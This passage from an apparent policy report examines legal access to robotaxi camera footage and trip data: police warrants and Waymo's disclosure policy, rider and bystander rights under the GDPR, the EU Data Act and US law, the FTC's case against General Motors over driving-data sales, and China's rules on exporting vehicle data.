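The law on cabin footage is also unsettled. In 1967 the Supreme Court listed a taxi among the places where people can rely on the Fourth Amendment. Irina Raicu, an internet ethics specialist at Santa Clara University, told Neuman that being in a car without another person "makes you think it's private". But Waymo tells riders that it films them, so police could argue that riders have accepted the camera just as they accept a human taxi driver, who could describe to police what happened in the back seat. That argument is weaker for a rider's companion who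 never saw the notice, and weaker still for a conversation recorded during a support call.

Exterior footage has the least constitutional protection, because anyone on the pavement could have seen the same thing, but the scale of the filming may change that. If robotaxis pass a corner every ten minutes, the fleet films it 144 times a day, and police could combine clips from many corners to follow one person. In 2021 another federal appeals court held that Baltimore police carried out a search when they used planes to photograph most of the city by day, because they could use the images to reconstruct people's movements. That reasoning would apply more strongly to a request to trace someone across a city for a week than to a request for one clip of a crash.

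The operator also has its own rights in footage on its servers. Police generally need the operator's consent or a legal order to take the video, even if a pedestrian in it cannot object to the search.

Techdirt's *Waymo Tells Cops*, written before *Chatrie*, warns that police might also rely on the automobile exception, which lets them search a car without a warrant. The article describes the exception as lowering the standard to reasonable suspicion, but police still need probable cause. The exception also concerns searches of the car itself, so it would not help them get video from a company's server.

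### Waymo's policy

Waymo says it generally requires a warrant or court order before giving video to police. A spokesperson told The Phoenix Focal that the company will "challenge, limit, or reject" requests that are overbroad or lack a valid legal basis (*Waymo Hit-and-Run Cases Stall as Police Requests for Camera Footage Go Unanswered*, 2026). Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, has described the policy similarly.

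Gizmodo's headline, *Waymo Says You're Not Getting Its Footage Without a Warrant*, overstates Waymo's policy. As Techdirt points out, many court orders require less proof than a warrant, and a subpoena requires no probable cause. A company whose policy accepts any "court order" could therefore release a rider's trip records without a warrant.

Waymo's privacy policy is even broader, allowing the company to disclose personal information in response to a "governmental request" and to protect the safety or property of Waymo, its customers or others. Elsewhere the policy refers to "enforceable" requests, but the section on disclosure omits that word. A clearer policy would state which legal document the company requires for each kind of data, and what counts as an emergency.

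Cruise had a similar policy. It told reporters in 2023 that it disclosed data only in response to legal process or to help someone in imminent danger. A year earlier it had given a looser condition, saying it might share information if public safety was at risk (Route Fifty, *Autonomous Vehicle Camera Footage Could Aid Police Investigations*, 2022).

### What police have asked for

The fullest count of search warrants comes from a Bloomberg investigation, reprinted in The Star as *Eyes everywhere* (2023). In San Francisco and Maricopa County, Arizona, reporters found nine warrants for Waymo's footage and one for Cruise's, though courts may have sealed others. The cases included burglaries, assaults, hit-and-runs and a murder. The table adds a case from Los Angeles and one from Chandler, Arizona, which Phoenix New Times covered in *Chandler Hit-and-Run Highlights Tech Companies' Cozy Relationship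 With Police* (2020).

| Case | What police sought | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hit-and-run on a cyclist, Chandler, 2019 | Video of a black Jeep within about one square mile and 30 minutes | A clip of a matching Jeep, without a legible plate |
| Murder of an Uber driver, San Francisco, 2021 | Hours of video from cars passing the area | Waymo supplied video, but it did not show the suspect's car |
| Alleged attempted kidnapping, Mesa, 2022 | Video from the Waymo that a teenager had hailed | The video contradicted the teenager's account |
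| Hit-and-run on a pedestrian, Los Angeles, 2025 | Video from a passing Waymo | Police published it to ask who the driver was |

Los Angeles police obtained a warrant for footage from a Waymo driverless car, according to Criminal Legal News' *Driverless Vehicles Are Newest Mass Surveillance Tool Law Enforcement*. They then posted the clip on YouTube with Waymo's confidentiality label still on it, according to 404 Media's *LAPD Publishes Crime Footage It Got From a Waymo Driverless Car*. The case shows that an operator loses control of footage once police have it. Police may publish a clip in which bystanders are recognisable, so the operator should blur them before handing it over.

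Waymo told Bloomberg that it blurs faces and number plates in the video it gives police. This suggests that company practice explains the blurred faces in the San Francisco burglary described earlier. Police have tried to get around the blurring, and two of the warrants asked for "a true and accurate depiction" of the recordings. Blurring every face and plate can make the footage useless if a plate is the evidence. It would be better to leave the suspect's car clear and blur the rest.

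Reports conflict on whether police used Waymo footage of the 2025 protests in Los Angeles against immigration raids, during which demonstrators vandalised the company's cars. Gizmodo reports that police had used robotaxi footage in protest investigations, always with warrants or subpoenas, but it does not identify a case. Neuman found no evidence that police had used Waymo video of the protesters. Outsiders cannot settle the question without a published record.

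Waymo does not disclose how often it shares footage, according to *Wired* reporting summarised by Gizmodo. The same Gizmodo article says the company systematically informs the public of police requests, which is hard to reconcile with that lack of disclosure. Neuman reports that Google received nearly 290,000 government requests for user data in the first half of 2025 across all its platforms, "including Waymo". But Waymo describes itself as independent of Google, and even if the total does include Waymo's requests, readers cannot tell how many there were. No other robotaxi operator seems to publish a count either. Uber has published such figures for its ordinary ride-hailing business, so compiling them is clearly manageable.

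### When the company calls the police

In the San Mateo case described earlier, Waymo contacted the police first. The teenagers had toy guns that fired water beads, and the car waited with them in a parking lot until officers arrived, according to Police1's *Waymo calls cops on passengers, delivers them to Calif. police* (2026). The police then posted "Parents do you know where your teens are? @waymo does!" on Facebook.

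A police spokesperson, Jeanine Luna, told Neuman that the detention was "wholly appropriate" and that the teenagers had been free to leave the car before the police came. It is unclear from the account whether anyone at Waymo watched the cabin video before the call, and the company did not respond to Neuman's questions.

Constitutional limits on searches apply to the government and to anyone acting on its behalf. A company that reports a rider on its own initiative needs no warrant, so no judge checks whether it understood what it saw. In San Mateo, a mistake about the guns could have been fatal because officers expected a firearm.

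An operator therefore needs a separate rule for when to report something to the police itself. Unless someone is already in danger, a trained employee should check the live video before calling, and should call only about a serious and immediate risk. The caller should give the car's location, describe what is visible and mention any doubt, for example that a gun may be a toy. For drinking or rowdiness, the employee could speak to the riders, end the trip somewhere safe or, if the account is a teenager's, call the parent.

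An operator can report an incident to police without handing over the recording. Once officers have reached the car, the emergency is usually over, and the operator can preserve the cabin video until they bring a warrant. If reporting an incident were enough to justify sharing the video, a company that requires a warrant when police ask for footage could avoid its own rule by calling them first.

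### Whether police should need a warrant

Police have a strong argument for getting footage when somebody hits a robotaxi and drives away. According to The Phoenix Focal, 43 of the 88 Waymo crashes reported to police in metropolitan Phoenix from September 2020 to December 2024 were hit-and-runs. In Chandler in 2023, a passenger photographed the fleeing car's plate, but officers let the case go inactive after repeatedly asking Waymo for video and never receiving it. Police might not spend hours on a warrant for a dented bumper, and a shop hit by a car could give them its security video without one.

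Josh Kolsrud, a former prosecutor, suspected that Waymo was reluctant because it wanted to avoid liability. Missy Cummings, who studies autonomous vehicles, thought the company might not want to reveal cases of braking for no reason. Neither offered evidence. Waymo did help police in at least one later case. According to Particle.news' *Motorcyclist Dies After Tempe Crash Involving Waymo Robotaxi and Hit-and-Run*, the company said it had given Tempe police the license plate of a car that fled after hitting a motorcyclist.

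Footage can also clear people. In the Mesa case, Detective Trisha Jackson saw no evidence of a crime in Waymo's video, so she closed the investigation sooner. Police might otherwise have spent weeks looking for an innocent man.

Supporters of a warrant rule point to the size of the archive. Police once had to visit every shop on a street to collect video, but now they can ask one company for footage of the whole neighbourhood. "They are essentially surveillance cameras on wheels," Chris Gilliard of the Social Science Research Council told Bloomberg. Most of the people filmed will never know about a request, so they cannot object to it, and a judge may be the only person outside the police and the company who examines it.

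Requiring a warrant need not cause much delay either. In the Chandler case of 2019, the detective wrote the warrant to Waymo 25 days after the crash, and the company took another 15 days to send the video. A judge later granted the detective a geofence warrant to Google on the day he received the application. Google had not replied when police suspended the case that November. Most of the delay came from the police and the companies. An early preservation request can protect footage in the meantime.

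Requiring a warrant makes most sense for cabin footage, trip records and any search of exterior footage by area. When somebody has hit the operator's car, the operator is the victim and can reasonably volunteer a short exterior clip showing the other vehicle, with bystanders blurred. That exception would deal with most of the Phoenix complaints without giving police general access to the archive.

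### Safeguards beyond a warrant

A warrant protects people poorly if it covers too much. The 2019 Chandler warrant is a fairly good model because it named a place, a half-hour period and a type of car, so Waymo could search the footage itself and send only the matches. The San Francisco murder warrant, by contrast, demanded hours of recordings. A fleet's rules could require staff to object to any request that lacks a start time, an end time or a geographic boundary.

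The operator should notify riders before disclosing their data, so they have time to challenge the request. If a judge orders secrecy, the operator can notify them when the order expires. It usually cannot notify passers-by because it does not know who they are, which is another reason to keep requests for exterior footage narrow.

Published counts of police requests and disclosures should separate subpoenas, orders, warrants, emergencies and voluntary disclosures. They should also show how many requests the company refused or narrowed, and how many riders and vehicles were affected. One warrant in *Chatrie* covered 19 phones, so a count of warrants alone would have understated its reach. Emergency disclosures need particular attention because no court reviews them in advance. In 2022 Amazon revealed that it had given Ring doorbell video to police in emergencies without the owners' permission,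 and lawmakers criticised the practice.

Operators should also refuse to provide standing feeds (continuous access to live or stored video). With a feed, police could search first and find a justification later, and the operator could no longer examine each request. The San Francisco police told reporters in 2022 that they do not use autonomous vehicles for secret surveillance, according to Route Fifty. None of the cases above involved a feed, so a ban would do little to hinder investigators at present.

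The most reliable safeguard is not to hold the data. In July 2025 Google moved its location histories from its servers to users' phones, and it says it can no longer use them to answer geofence warrants. A robotaxi operator needs to keep some record of each ride, but it cannot give police footage that the car has overwritten.

### Disclosure in Britain and the European Union

European law distinguishes permission to disclose data from a duty to disclose it. In Britain, an operator can give police personal data without telling the person concerned if telling them would harm the investigation. This exemption lifts certain data protection duties but does not require the operator to hand anything over. To compel disclosure, police can seek a warrant from a magistrate or, for many confidential business records, a production order from a judge. Trip records would probably count as confidential,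 but street footage might not.

British operators can also report crimes more easily now that preventing and detecting crime is a recognised legitimate interest. They must still show that the disclosure is necessary, and a whole evening of cabin video would be hard to justify if two minutes show the offence.

In the EU, a binding order under EU or national law legally obliges the operator to disclose the data. Without one, the operator usually has to rely on legitimate interests as its legal basis, and under the GDPR's preamble, reporting a possible crime to the authorities counts as such an interest. But the regulation restricts the handling of data about criminal offences, so reporting one assault is much easier to justify than keeping a list of suspicious riders. A separate EU directive governs what police do with the data afterwards.

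Each EU member state decides who approves police demands, within the limits of EU law. In *Prokuratuur*, a 2021 case from Estonia, the EU's Court of Justice held that police may obtain phone traffic and location data that reveal details of a person's private life only to fight serious crime or prevent serious threats to public security. A court or independent body must normally approve access first, and the court found that Estonia's public prosecutor was not independent enough to do so. As in *Chatrie*, the protection applied even if the data covered only a short period. The ruling concerned telecoms companies, so it does not directly cover a robotaxi's trip records, but the privacy argument is much the same.

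### Handling a request step by step

Suppose a detective in California emails an operator five days after a burglary. The detective asks for all video recorded within half a mile of the house between 8 p.m. and midnight, and the names of all riders dropped off nearby. The operator follows the retention schedule given earlier.

1. **Receipt.** A trained employee logs the request and calls the police department on its published number to confirm that the detective sent it. Criminals have posed as police officers to obtain data from technology companies.
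2. **Preservation.** The employee places a legal hold on the matching exterior clips, cabin footage and trip records that day, without disclosing anything. Any unblurred originals have only two days left before deletion, and the cabin footage has nine.
3. **Legal basis.** An email cannot compel disclosure, and nobody is in immediate danger. The operator asks for a warrant and explains what it can search for, without revealing what it has found.
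4. **Narrowing.** A neighbour's doorbell camera shows a white van leaving at 9.40 p.m. The operator suggests a radius of a tenth of a mile and the 20 minutes around that time. This cuts the area to one twenty-fifth and the period to one twelfth, so the search covers about one three-hundredth as much footage if traffic is even. The detective drops the riders' names, because nothing suggests that the burglar came by robotaxi.
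5. **Review.** A judge signs the narrower warrant. Three robotaxis passed during those 20 minutes, and one of them filmed the van. A second employee checks that the clip falls within the warrant.
6. **Notice.** The clip contains no rider data, so the operator has no rider to notify. If the warrant had covered a trip record, the operator would have told the rider before sending it, unless a judge had ordered secrecy.
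7. **Disclosure.** The operator sends the clip through an encrypted link, with the van's plate visible and other plates and faces blurred. It includes the file's hash, the camera's clock error and a note of what it blurred. It also reports that the other two cars did not film the van, since that may matter to the defence.
8. **Logging and release.** The log records who asked, on what legal basis, what the operator refused and what it sent. The operator lifts the hold on everything outside the warrant, adds the request to its published count and checks every three months whether the case still needs the original clip. When the case ends, it deletes the clip unless another rule requires it to keep it.

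## Access for passengers, passers-by, owners, crash victims and insurers

Privacy law in Europe and California lets people request a copy of the data a company holds about them, so a passenger can ask for the video of their own ride without a warrant. In many cases, people can also demand that the company delete their data. Passers-by have similar rights but find them harder to use, and an injured cyclist may have to go to court to get the data.

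### What passengers can ask for

Under the GDPR, a rider can request a copy of all their personal data and an explanation of why the operator has it, who receives it and how long the operator will keep it. The operator must normally reply free of charge within a month, but can take two more months if the request is complex. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that the copy must reproduce the data faithfully, so an operator asked for cabin footage probably could not just confirm that it had filmed the ride.

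California gives a business 45 days to reply to a request, and another 45 if it needs them. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that the right to see data includes inferences, so a rider could ask which frequent destinations an operator has inferred. The right to delete is narrower because it covers only data the business collected from the person, and a company could argue that it did not collect an inference from anyone.

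These reply times are longer than some retention periods. The schedule given earlier deletes ordinary cabin footage after 14 days, so a rider who asks for it on day 10 might learn a month later that it no longer exists. British law makes it a crime to destroy requested data to prevent its disclosure, but allows deletion that would have happened anyway. The operator should therefore exempt the footage from deletion on the day the request arrives.

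Waymo warns Europeans that it may limit their rights if answering a request would reveal personal data about someone else. This matters most for cabin footage, because passengers who ride together appear in the same frames. The operator can usually blur the other passenger and remove their voice, so it would struggle to justify refusing outright. A passenger without an account can make a request through a separate form, but will probably have to say which ride they were on.

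The right to deletion has more exceptions than the right of access. An operator can refuse to delete data that is under a legal hold or within a legal minimum retention period, and it can keep a trip record while the fare is in dispute. When it deletes data, it generally also has to notify the companies it gave the data to.

### Finding a stranger in the footage

People in Britain who think a Waymo car filmed them can use an online form to request a blurred 30-second clip or ask for erasure. They give the place, date and time, and Waymo warns that precision about all three is "critical".

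A car travelling at 30 km/h may have a pedestrian in view for only a few seconds, and few people note the exact minute a taxi passes them. If the pedestrian is wrong about the time by two minutes, the car may have been a kilometre away at the time they give. An operator could allow for this by searching its location records for every car that came within 50 metres of the place in the surrounding half-hour. This search doesn't require analysing anyone's face.

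The law allows Waymo to ask for these details. Under the GDPR, a company need not collect or keep extra data just to identify people. If it can show that it cannot identify the person asking, most of that person's rights, including access and erasure, do not apply unless they supply information that makes identification possible. Without this rule, an operator might have to run face recognition on everyone in its archive to find one pedestrian. But it also means people must tell the company more about themselves, perhaps by sending a photograph or describing what they were wearing, to find out what it already has. The operator should use those details only for the search and then delete them.

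The operator also has to consider who is requesting footage and why. A man who wants to know when his former partner leaves home could request video of her street at 8 a.m. and claim to be in it. Blurring her face offers limited protection, because he would recognise her coat and front door.

Waymo does not state whether it leaves the requester's own face visible. If it blurs everyone, the requester cannot see what Waymo recorded of them, and the clip is arguably not a faithful copy. A better procedure would be to identify the requester in the clip by comparing it with a photograph of them, then blur everyone else.

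To meet an erasure request, the operator has to find the person in its footage, then delete the clip or permanently blur them in every copy. Under the earlier schedule, unblurred originals last only seven days, so the operator could often reply that it had already deleted the footage. Requests about scenes it keeps for three years for testing are harder, because a passer-by can object to that use and the operator then needs compelling grounds to keep their face in the library.

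Passers-by in California are in a weaker position. State law does not require a business to link data to a person if it does not normally keep the data that way. In its policy, Waymo directs Americans to a general help page and a phone number, and does not mention an equivalent of the British form.

### Who counts as the "user" of a robotaxi

The EU's Data Act gives users of connected products, including cars, a separate right to the data those products generate, whether or not it is personal. The Act has applied since 12 September 2025 and covers only data generated since then. Users can get the data themselves or have the company that holds the data, often the manufacturer, send it to someone else, such as an independent repairer.

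The European Commission's *Guidance on vehicle data, accompanying Regulation (EU) 2023/2854* (2025) gives examples of what the right covers, but does not bind the courts.

| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
| Raw camera images and lidar point clouds | Objects the software detected and classified |
| Radar signals before object detection | Predicted paths |
| Speed, acceleration and position | Risk assessments and driving-assistance commands |
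| Fault codes | Analysis of how severe a crash was |
| Trip summaries | Output of route-planning algorithms |

A user could therefore obtain video of a pedestrian stepping off the kerb, but not the record of whether the software recognised a pedestrian. The act excludes creative content such as films, but the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions Data Act* (2026) treats images from a car's collision-warning cameras as sensor readings, because they are not made for people to watch.

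The right also excludes data that the car deletes immediately after processing, if no one can retrieve them. Users can therefore obtain less data from operators that follow the advice to process data in the vehicle. The right can cover data in a rolling buffer, because the European Commission includes data that a product stores even temporarily, provided the company can access them without disproportionate effort.

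Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2854 (Data Act)* (2023), a user is someone who owns the product, has temporary contractual rights to use it, or receives a related digital service. An operator that buys its cars from a carmaker is a user and can demand data from the carmaker. If it leases them, the operator and the leasing company may both be users. A private owner who lends a car to a robotaxi network would also be a user. But if a single company builds, owns and runs the cars, it is both the user and the holder of the data, so an owner's right to the data gives outsiders no access to it.

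The act might not apply at all to a company that makes robotaxis for its own use. It covers a product only once it is on the EU market, which means that ownership, possession or another property right has passed from one business to another after manufacture. The company could argue that it has never transferred its robotaxis to anyone. Prototypes are also exempt.

The passenger's position is less clear. The act's preamble mentions people who use car sharing, but they rent a car and drive it. Gleiss Lutz's *Data Act Glossar* reads the definition as requiring a contractual right to use the product for a fixed period. A robotaxi passenger buys a journey and has no more right to the car than a passenger in an ordinary taxi.

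The passenger's best argument is that the app is a related service. The European Commission lists unlocking doors and starting the engine remotely as examples of such services, and a robotaxi app may let the rider unlock the car and start the trip. If that is enough, every rider is a user. It seems more natural to read the term narrowly and exclude the app, because the operator provides it to sell rides, not to give customers control of a car. But the wording is open enough that a passenger could test the question in court.

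Passengers would gain little by winning that case. Where a product has several users, each should have access to the data they generate, according to the recital in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter II*. The holder may anonymise or leave out other people's personal data, and the GDPR takes priority if it conflicts with the Data Act. Most of what a rider would want is personal data, which the GDPR already lets them request. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, states in its glossary entry *user* that the Data Act's rights apply only to users established in the EU, so an American tourist could not rely on them.

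### Who owns crash recorder data in the United States

In the *Driver Privacy Act of 2015*, the U.S. Congress made the data in an event data recorder the property of the vehicle's owner or, if the vehicle is leased, the lessee. Anyone else needs one of five grounds to access them:

- a court or another authority with jurisdiction authorises it
- an owner or lessee consents, which can include agreeing to a subscription that describes how the data will be used
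- federal safety investigators need the data
- emergency medical care requires them
- researchers need them for traffic safety

Investigators and researchers may not disclose the owner's identity with the data.

The act protects the driver of a private car against the manufacturer, the insurer and the police, but in a robotaxi it protects the operator, because the operator usually owns or leases the car. An injured passenger has no property right in the recording of the crash and, like a pedestrian, needs the operator's consent or a court order to get it.

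The law firm Hirst Applegate points out that the act requires the consent of "an" owner, not necessarily the person who owned the car at the time of the crash. An insurer that takes ownership of a wrecked robotaxi after paying for it might therefore be able to authorise the download.

The act covers only the ordinary crash recorder. The federal definition of that recorder excludes audio and video, so the act does not cover ownership of the sensor log or cabin footage. A bill in Congress, the DRIVER Act, would address owners' access to vehicle data more broadly, though its status may have changed since this was written. AVOA, a vehicle owners' group, argues that fleets need such access to maintain their vehicles and manage safety, according to Auto Rental News.

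### What happened when drivers asked for their data

*Normalized Surveillance in the Datafied Car* (Perry and Ammari, 2026) is based on interviews with 16 Americans, each lasting 45 to 90 minutes, about their cars' data collection. The participants drove private cars with driver assistance, including 12 Teslas, though the study calls them users of autonomous vehicles. All had used such a car at least three times a week for six months. The researchers recruited them through social media and a volunteer website, then grouped their answers into themes.

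Only three drivers expressed specific privacy concerns about their cars. Most of the others compared the car with phones and websites that already tracked them, and ten thought the manufacturer needed the data to improve its software. One driver noticed that he could stop sharing his location on his phone but not in the car, but this did not worry him.

Only one participant, a privacy researcher in California, obtained her own logs. Tesla's privacy portal can take up to 30 days to prepare a copy. Her copy included door opening and closing times, tyre pressures and the car's speed every second. "I did not expect to see this level of detail," she told the interviewers, although she struggled to name a specific harm.

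Perry and Ammari blame geographic restrictions for the other participants' lack of access, and call for universal access rights. Their sample is too small to show how common the problem is, and it included a second Californian who did not obtain logs. The law has also changed, and Waymo now lists access rights under the laws of Texas and Virginia, where three of the participants lived. The study does show that a right of access may achieve little when the reply is a long table of readings. A robotaxi operator could send riders a map of their trips and a list of the videos it still has, with the deletion date of each.

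### How crash victims secure evidence

A crash victim needs the operator to keep the evidence and later hand it over. In the United States, the usual first step is a preservation letter, which warns a company that a claim is likely and lists the data it should keep. A company must preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. The letter does not create this duty, but it makes it hard for the company to deny that it expected a lawsuit.

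If a company then loses electronic evidence through carelessness and nobody can replace it, a federal judge can order measures to repair the harm to the victim's case. The judge can tell the jury to presume that the data were unfavourable, or decide the case against the company, only if the company meant to deprive the victim of the evidence. State courts have their own rules.

The letter should give the place, time and vehicle number, and ask for all the records that the operator's crash procedure should protect, including footage from other cars in the fleet. Sending it quickly matters more than getting the legal wording right, because the operator may keep the full sensor log for only a day. A friend or relative can write the letter while the victim is in hospital.

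A crash victim who sues can demand the files in discovery, the stage at which each side must disclose evidence. The operator can object that the request is too broad or would expose trade secrets. A judge can then narrow the request or let only the victim's lawyers and experts see the material. This process fails if the operator wrongly denies having the data, as Tesla did for years in *Benavides*. Unlike a pedestrian, an injured passenger may have agreed to ride terms that require arbitration, where disclosure is often more limited.

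In England, a court can order disclosure before a claim begins if both sides are likely to be parties to it and early disclosure would help settle the dispute or save costs. A victim in Britain or the EU can also make an access request without suing anyone. The reply should include video of the victim, but the operator may dispute whether the software's predictions count as the victim's personal data.

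The EU's new product liability directive will give crash victims more help. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while older robotaxis stay under the previous rules. If a victim presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume the product defective if the manufacturer does not disclose it. Victims will need to check how their country has put the directive into law.

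### What General Motors sold

Insurers and other companies can also buy driving data. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, announced a case against General Motors (GM) over alleged sales of this kind, and it finalised the case a year later. GM's cars had human drivers, but the cars sent GM the kind of location data that a robotaxi fleet collects. The table summarises the allegations in the FTC's *Complaint*, which GM neither admitted nor denied.

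| What GM sold | Who bought it | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| Precise location every three seconds, with speed, time and a trip code | The data company Wejo from 2018, then the consultancy Jacobs from January 2024 | Transport planning, outdoor advertising analysis, choosing sites for shops |
| Names and addresses with hard braking, acceleration and speeds above 80 mph | Verisk, under a 2016 contract | Reports for insurers |
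| Similar data, plus seat belt use and location | LexisNexis Risk Solutions, under a 2019 contract | Reports for insurers |

A car that records its location every three seconds produces 1,200 locations in an hour's drive. GM first collected these data from about 500,000 vehicles for internal purposes, then expanded collection to about nine million because a buyer's contract required it. One driver's record showed the car circling a hospital car park. Some of Wejo's customers also learned which radio station people were listening to.

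The driving data came from Smart Driver, a feature that GM presented as a way for people to assess their own driving. Drivers could earn badges, and GM told them the feature was not meant to judge whether they obeyed traffic laws. The enrolment screen had a single button for accepting both Smart Driver and unrelated maintenance alerts, so drivers who wanted low tyre pressure warnings also had to accept the tracking.

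Verisk and LexisNexis typically compiled six months of driving events into a report. Some insurers then refused cover, cancelled policies or raised premiums, and many drivers learned of the tracking only when their insurer notified them. "I pay you, now you're making me pay more to my insurance company," one driver told GM. The Record's *FTC proposes 5-year ban on GM selling sensitive driver info* reports that GM responded to the FTC's case by saying it had already closed Smart Driver and ended its contracts with both companies.

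### The terms GM accepted

The FTC's *Decision and Order* bans GM for five years from giving location and driving data to consumer reporting agencies, such as Verisk and LexisNexis. For the order's full 20 years, GM generally needs a driver's express consent to collect, use or share such data, and separate consent for each unrelated service. GM must let drivers obtain and delete their data, and must let them switch off location collection if their car has the technology to do so. It must also publish a retention schedule with a specific deletion time for each type of data.

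GM had 180 days to delete the data it already held, except data kept for purposes such as legal holds, warranty claims and product research. It must also ask earlier buyers of the data to delete their copies, and cannot supply them with more until they confirm that they received the request. A buyer could confirm receipt without deleting anything, so a stricter contract would require proof of deletion.

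Two trade groups, one for insurers and one for data companies, objected to the five-year ban. Both argued that it would harm drivers, and the insurers' group added that it would limit competition in policies priced by driving style. The FTC replied in *In the Matter of General Motors LLC et al* (2026) that drivers can still send their data directly to an insurer through an app or a device in the car. That answers much of the objection, because a careful driver can still seek a discount and knows who receives the data.

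California reached its own settlement with GM in May 2026, with a penalty of $12.75 million, subject to court approval. GM had reportedly made about $20 million nationwide from Verisk and LexisNexis, according to the California Attorney General's *Consumers Must Be in the Driver's Seat* (2026). The state also accused GM of keeping driving data long after it needed the data to run its in-car service, and then selling it. A shorter retention period would have left GM with less data to sell. Californian drivers probably did not pay higher premiums as a result, because state law bars insurers from using driving data to set rates.

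The federal order does not protect robotaxi passengers, because it binds only GM and covers cars that individuals use personally, not vehicles that fleet companies use. Other operators can still copy its terms on separate consent and published deletion dates. They should be more cautious about copying its exception for research and product improvement, which lets GM use identifiable data internally without consent.

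Insurers have less use for a robotaxi passenger's braking record than for a human driver's, because the software does the braking. The operator's insurer will want crash files and can require them in its policy. An insurer that has paid a victim can often take over the victim's claim and seek the same files in court. Neither insurer needs the names or routes of passengers who were not in the crash. A health or life insurer might learn more from records of trips to a clinic, so an operator's rules should ban sales of trip records to insurers of any kind.

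### Advertising and sale under Waymo's policy

Waymo says it may "sell" or "share" identifiers and online activity, and the recipients can include social media platforms and other advertising partners. It does not mention trip records or cabin footage in its statement about sales, but a company that helps it deliver adverts may receive personal data as a service provider.

Californians can opt out through a web page or a browser setting that automatically signals sites not to sell their data. Some signals may cover only the browser or device that sent them, so a rider who opts out on a laptop may have to do so again on a phone. An operator could avoid this by applying the choice to the rider's whole account. Waymo says it does not knowingly sell or share the data of anyone under 16. In Europe, Waymo asks for consent to marketing where the law requires it, and riders have an absolute right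 to object to direct marketing.

Waymo will not share riders' personal data with Google for Google's own purposes, with exceptions that include the rider's consent and the disclosures described elsewhere in its policy. One of those disclosures allows Waymo to share "any and all personal information" with a company that buys Waymo or some of its assets.

After Wejo went bankrupt, Jacobs bought its assets and signed a new contract for GM's location data the same day. An operator's rules should require a buyer to keep the existing deletion dates and obtain fresh consent for any new use. Waymo promises not to reduce riders' rights under its policy without their explicit consent, but passers-by in its footage have no account through which a buyer could ask for their consent.

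## Sending fleet data across borders

A company that sends footage to another country, or lets staff there watch it, may enable that country's government to obtain it. A deletion date offers little protection if the government orders the company to hand over a copy before then. Several countries therefore treat street footage and detailed maps as a matter of security as well as privacy.

A fleet that passes a barracks gate many times a day records when the guards change and which number plates come and go, whereas a single picture of the gate shows little that a passing tourist could not see. Trip records can show which officials visit a ministry late at night. Robotaxi maps can record lane widths, gradients and the clearance under bridges in great detail, which would help an army plan a route for heavy vehicles.

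### Storage, viewing and legal orders

Suppose a robotaxi films a street in Munich, the operator stores the clip in Frankfurt, and an engineer in California opens it. The file stays in Germany, but European data protection authorities treat access from outside the EU by a separate company, even one in the same group, as a transfer. American authorities may also be able to demand the clip, because an American company controls it. A rule that covers only the location of servers doesn't address remote access or government demands for data.

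The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets authorities order communications and cloud storage providers under US jurisdiction to produce data they control, wherever it is stored. The Act may not cover a robotaxi operator directly, but it could cover the company that hosts the operator's footage. China's intelligence law obliges organisations to support state intelligence work. If the operator encrypts the footage and keeps the keys, the host cannot hand over readable footage in response to a foreign order, but encryption does not protect against an order to the operator itself.

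Some countries also limit how companies may respond to foreign orders to hand over data. China's Data Security Law forbids giving data stored in China to a foreign court or police force without official approval. If a crash victim persuaded an American judge to order the release of video stored in Shanghai, an operator without that approval would have to break one country's law to obey the other's.

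### China's export rules

China has the most detailed rules on exporting vehicle data. Eight government bodies issued new guidelines on 30 January 2026, effective immediately, according to Zhao, Sima and Xu of King & Wood Mallesons. The guidelines cover carmakers and companies that provide autonomous driving or mobility services. Data stored in China count as exported if anyone abroad can access or download them, as the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues Formal Guidelines on Cross-Border Transfers of Automotive Data* shows. For example, a company exports a clip if it lets an engineer in California open it on a Shanghai server.

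China requires companies to pass a government security assessment before exporting any "important data", a legal category for data whose misuse could harm national security or the public interest. *行稳致远* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, explains 29 rules for identifying such data. The table shows the rules that matter most to a robotaxi fleet.

| Data | What makes them important data |
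|---|---|
| Footage and locations | They reveal a military zone, a defence research site or a government or party office at county level or above |
| Scenes with police | They show security at a major event or officers dealing with an incident, including a traffic accident |
| Traffic flows | They reflect a large city's economic activity over 30 days or more, or cover a whole junction for over a month |
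| Faces outside the car | The shorter side of the box around the face is at least 32 pixels |
| Number plates outside the car | The shorter side of the box is at least 16 pixels |
| Large collections | At least 2,000 hours of original video or 10 million pictures, or material generated from them |
| Large fleets | Sensor or location data from at least 100,000 vehicles |
| Remote control commands | Any command that can start, steer or brake a car in China, however few cars it covers |

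The earlier hypothetical fleet of 1,000 robotaxis drives a total of 15,600 hours a day. If it uploads 1% of its footage, the uploads reach 2,000 hours in 13 days, or in about 11 hours if regulators count each car's 29 cameras separately. The guidelines also forbid companies from splitting data into smaller batches to avoid an assessment.

Crash files are especially hard to send abroad because footage of police dealing with a collision may be important data, even if it lasts only a minute. An operator may therefore have to wait for an assessment before its engineers abroad can watch it. Blurring helps an operator follow the rules on faces and plates, but 段 and colleagues read those rules as requiring it to blur every face and plate above the size limits. None of the blurring tools tested earlier protected every face.

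Exporting personal data that are not important data can also require an assessment. The threshold is 1 million people in a calendar year, or 10,000 if the data are sensitive. Chinese law treats a person's movements as sensitive, so the lower threshold applies to trip records. A service with 400,000 rides a week would probably reach it within a day. Below the threshold, an operator exporting trip records generally needs a standard contract with the recipient or a certificate from an approved body. The new guidelines are looser than the 2021 rules in one respect, because personal data on more than 100,000 people no longer automatically count as important data, according to DLA Piper's *China new guidance on data transfer and identification of important data* (2026).

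The guidelines exempt some data a company has already reported to regulators, such as details of security flaws, but lawyers disagree about whether the exemption covers important data. DLA Piper says it does not, while 段 and colleagues think it can. An operator should ask the regulator before sending such a report abroad.

Chinese mapping law also requires a company, before applying for an assessment, to get separate approval or a map review for coordinates, images and lidar point clouds that count as mapping data. In principle only organisations with a mapping licence may collect and process such data, and they normally do so inside China. 段 and colleagues conclude that lawful exports of mapping data are rare. A foreign operator will usually need a licensed Chinese partner, which will also have access to the footage.

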